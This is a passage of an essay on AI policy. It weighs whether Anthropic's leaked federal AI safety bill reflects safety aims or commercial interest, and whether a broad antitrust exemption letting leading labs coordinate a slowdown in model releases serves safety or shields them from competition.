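In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Mowshowitz was less critical and thought the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

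The investment view explains the draft's high bar, since a lab earns nothing from a model it can't release. The protection view explains it even better, because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models offline in June with a single letter. Lutnick's concern that foreign intelligence officers might exploit the models would probably not have met the draft's test of an imminent catastrophe. If the bill also limited the department's powers under export law, it would have prevented a repeat of the June order.

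The draft is harder to explain on the policy view. Anthropic had publicly called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, and its February announcement had opposed preemption without stronger federal safeguards. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the same proposals it had advocated since June. It may have thought that a weaker bill was the most Congress would pass, or that clear limits would make the blocking power harder to abuse. But a company seeking the strictest possible law would hardly have opened negotiations with such a high bar.

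After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei then opposed broad preemption in his November essay. Criticism from safety advocates seems to have moved the company towards a position that was worse for its earnings. Anthropic may have changed its mind because it shares the critics' aims, or because its reputation with them and its own staff has commercial value.

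### Permission to slow down together

Competition law normally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. If the leading labs agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers would pay the same price for a worse product than they would otherwise have had. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of such an agreement and claims it could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements in favour of a slowdown do not amount to an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need better evidence than the essay and the friendly replies to it.

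Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out.

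An exemption could be very profitable. Suppose five labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to stop their customers from moving to one of the other four. If all five wait six months, each can postpone the expense and keep selling its current model, while customers go six months without a better one. The labs would gain less if a company outside the agreement, perhaps a Chinese one, caught up in that time, so they have a further reason to want curbs on Chinese models.

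The labs also have a good safety argument, since a lab that delays alone may achieve little. If fear of a lawsuit prevents labs from even discussing a joint delay, the law makes everyone less safe.

The terms of the exemption a lab seeks would help show whether it wants safety or relief from competition. A lab that wanted only safety could accept a narrow exemption, limited to security standards and testing periods, with a government agency supervising the talks. It could also do without an exemption if Congress made every lab wait, because the labs would then not need to agree among themselves. A lab that wanted relief from competition would push for broad permission and little supervision. The request to Congress was broad, which supports the administration's suspicion. Amodei's November proposal would put the waiting period into law and let a government agency lengthen it, so the labs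 could not decide among themselves how long to wait.
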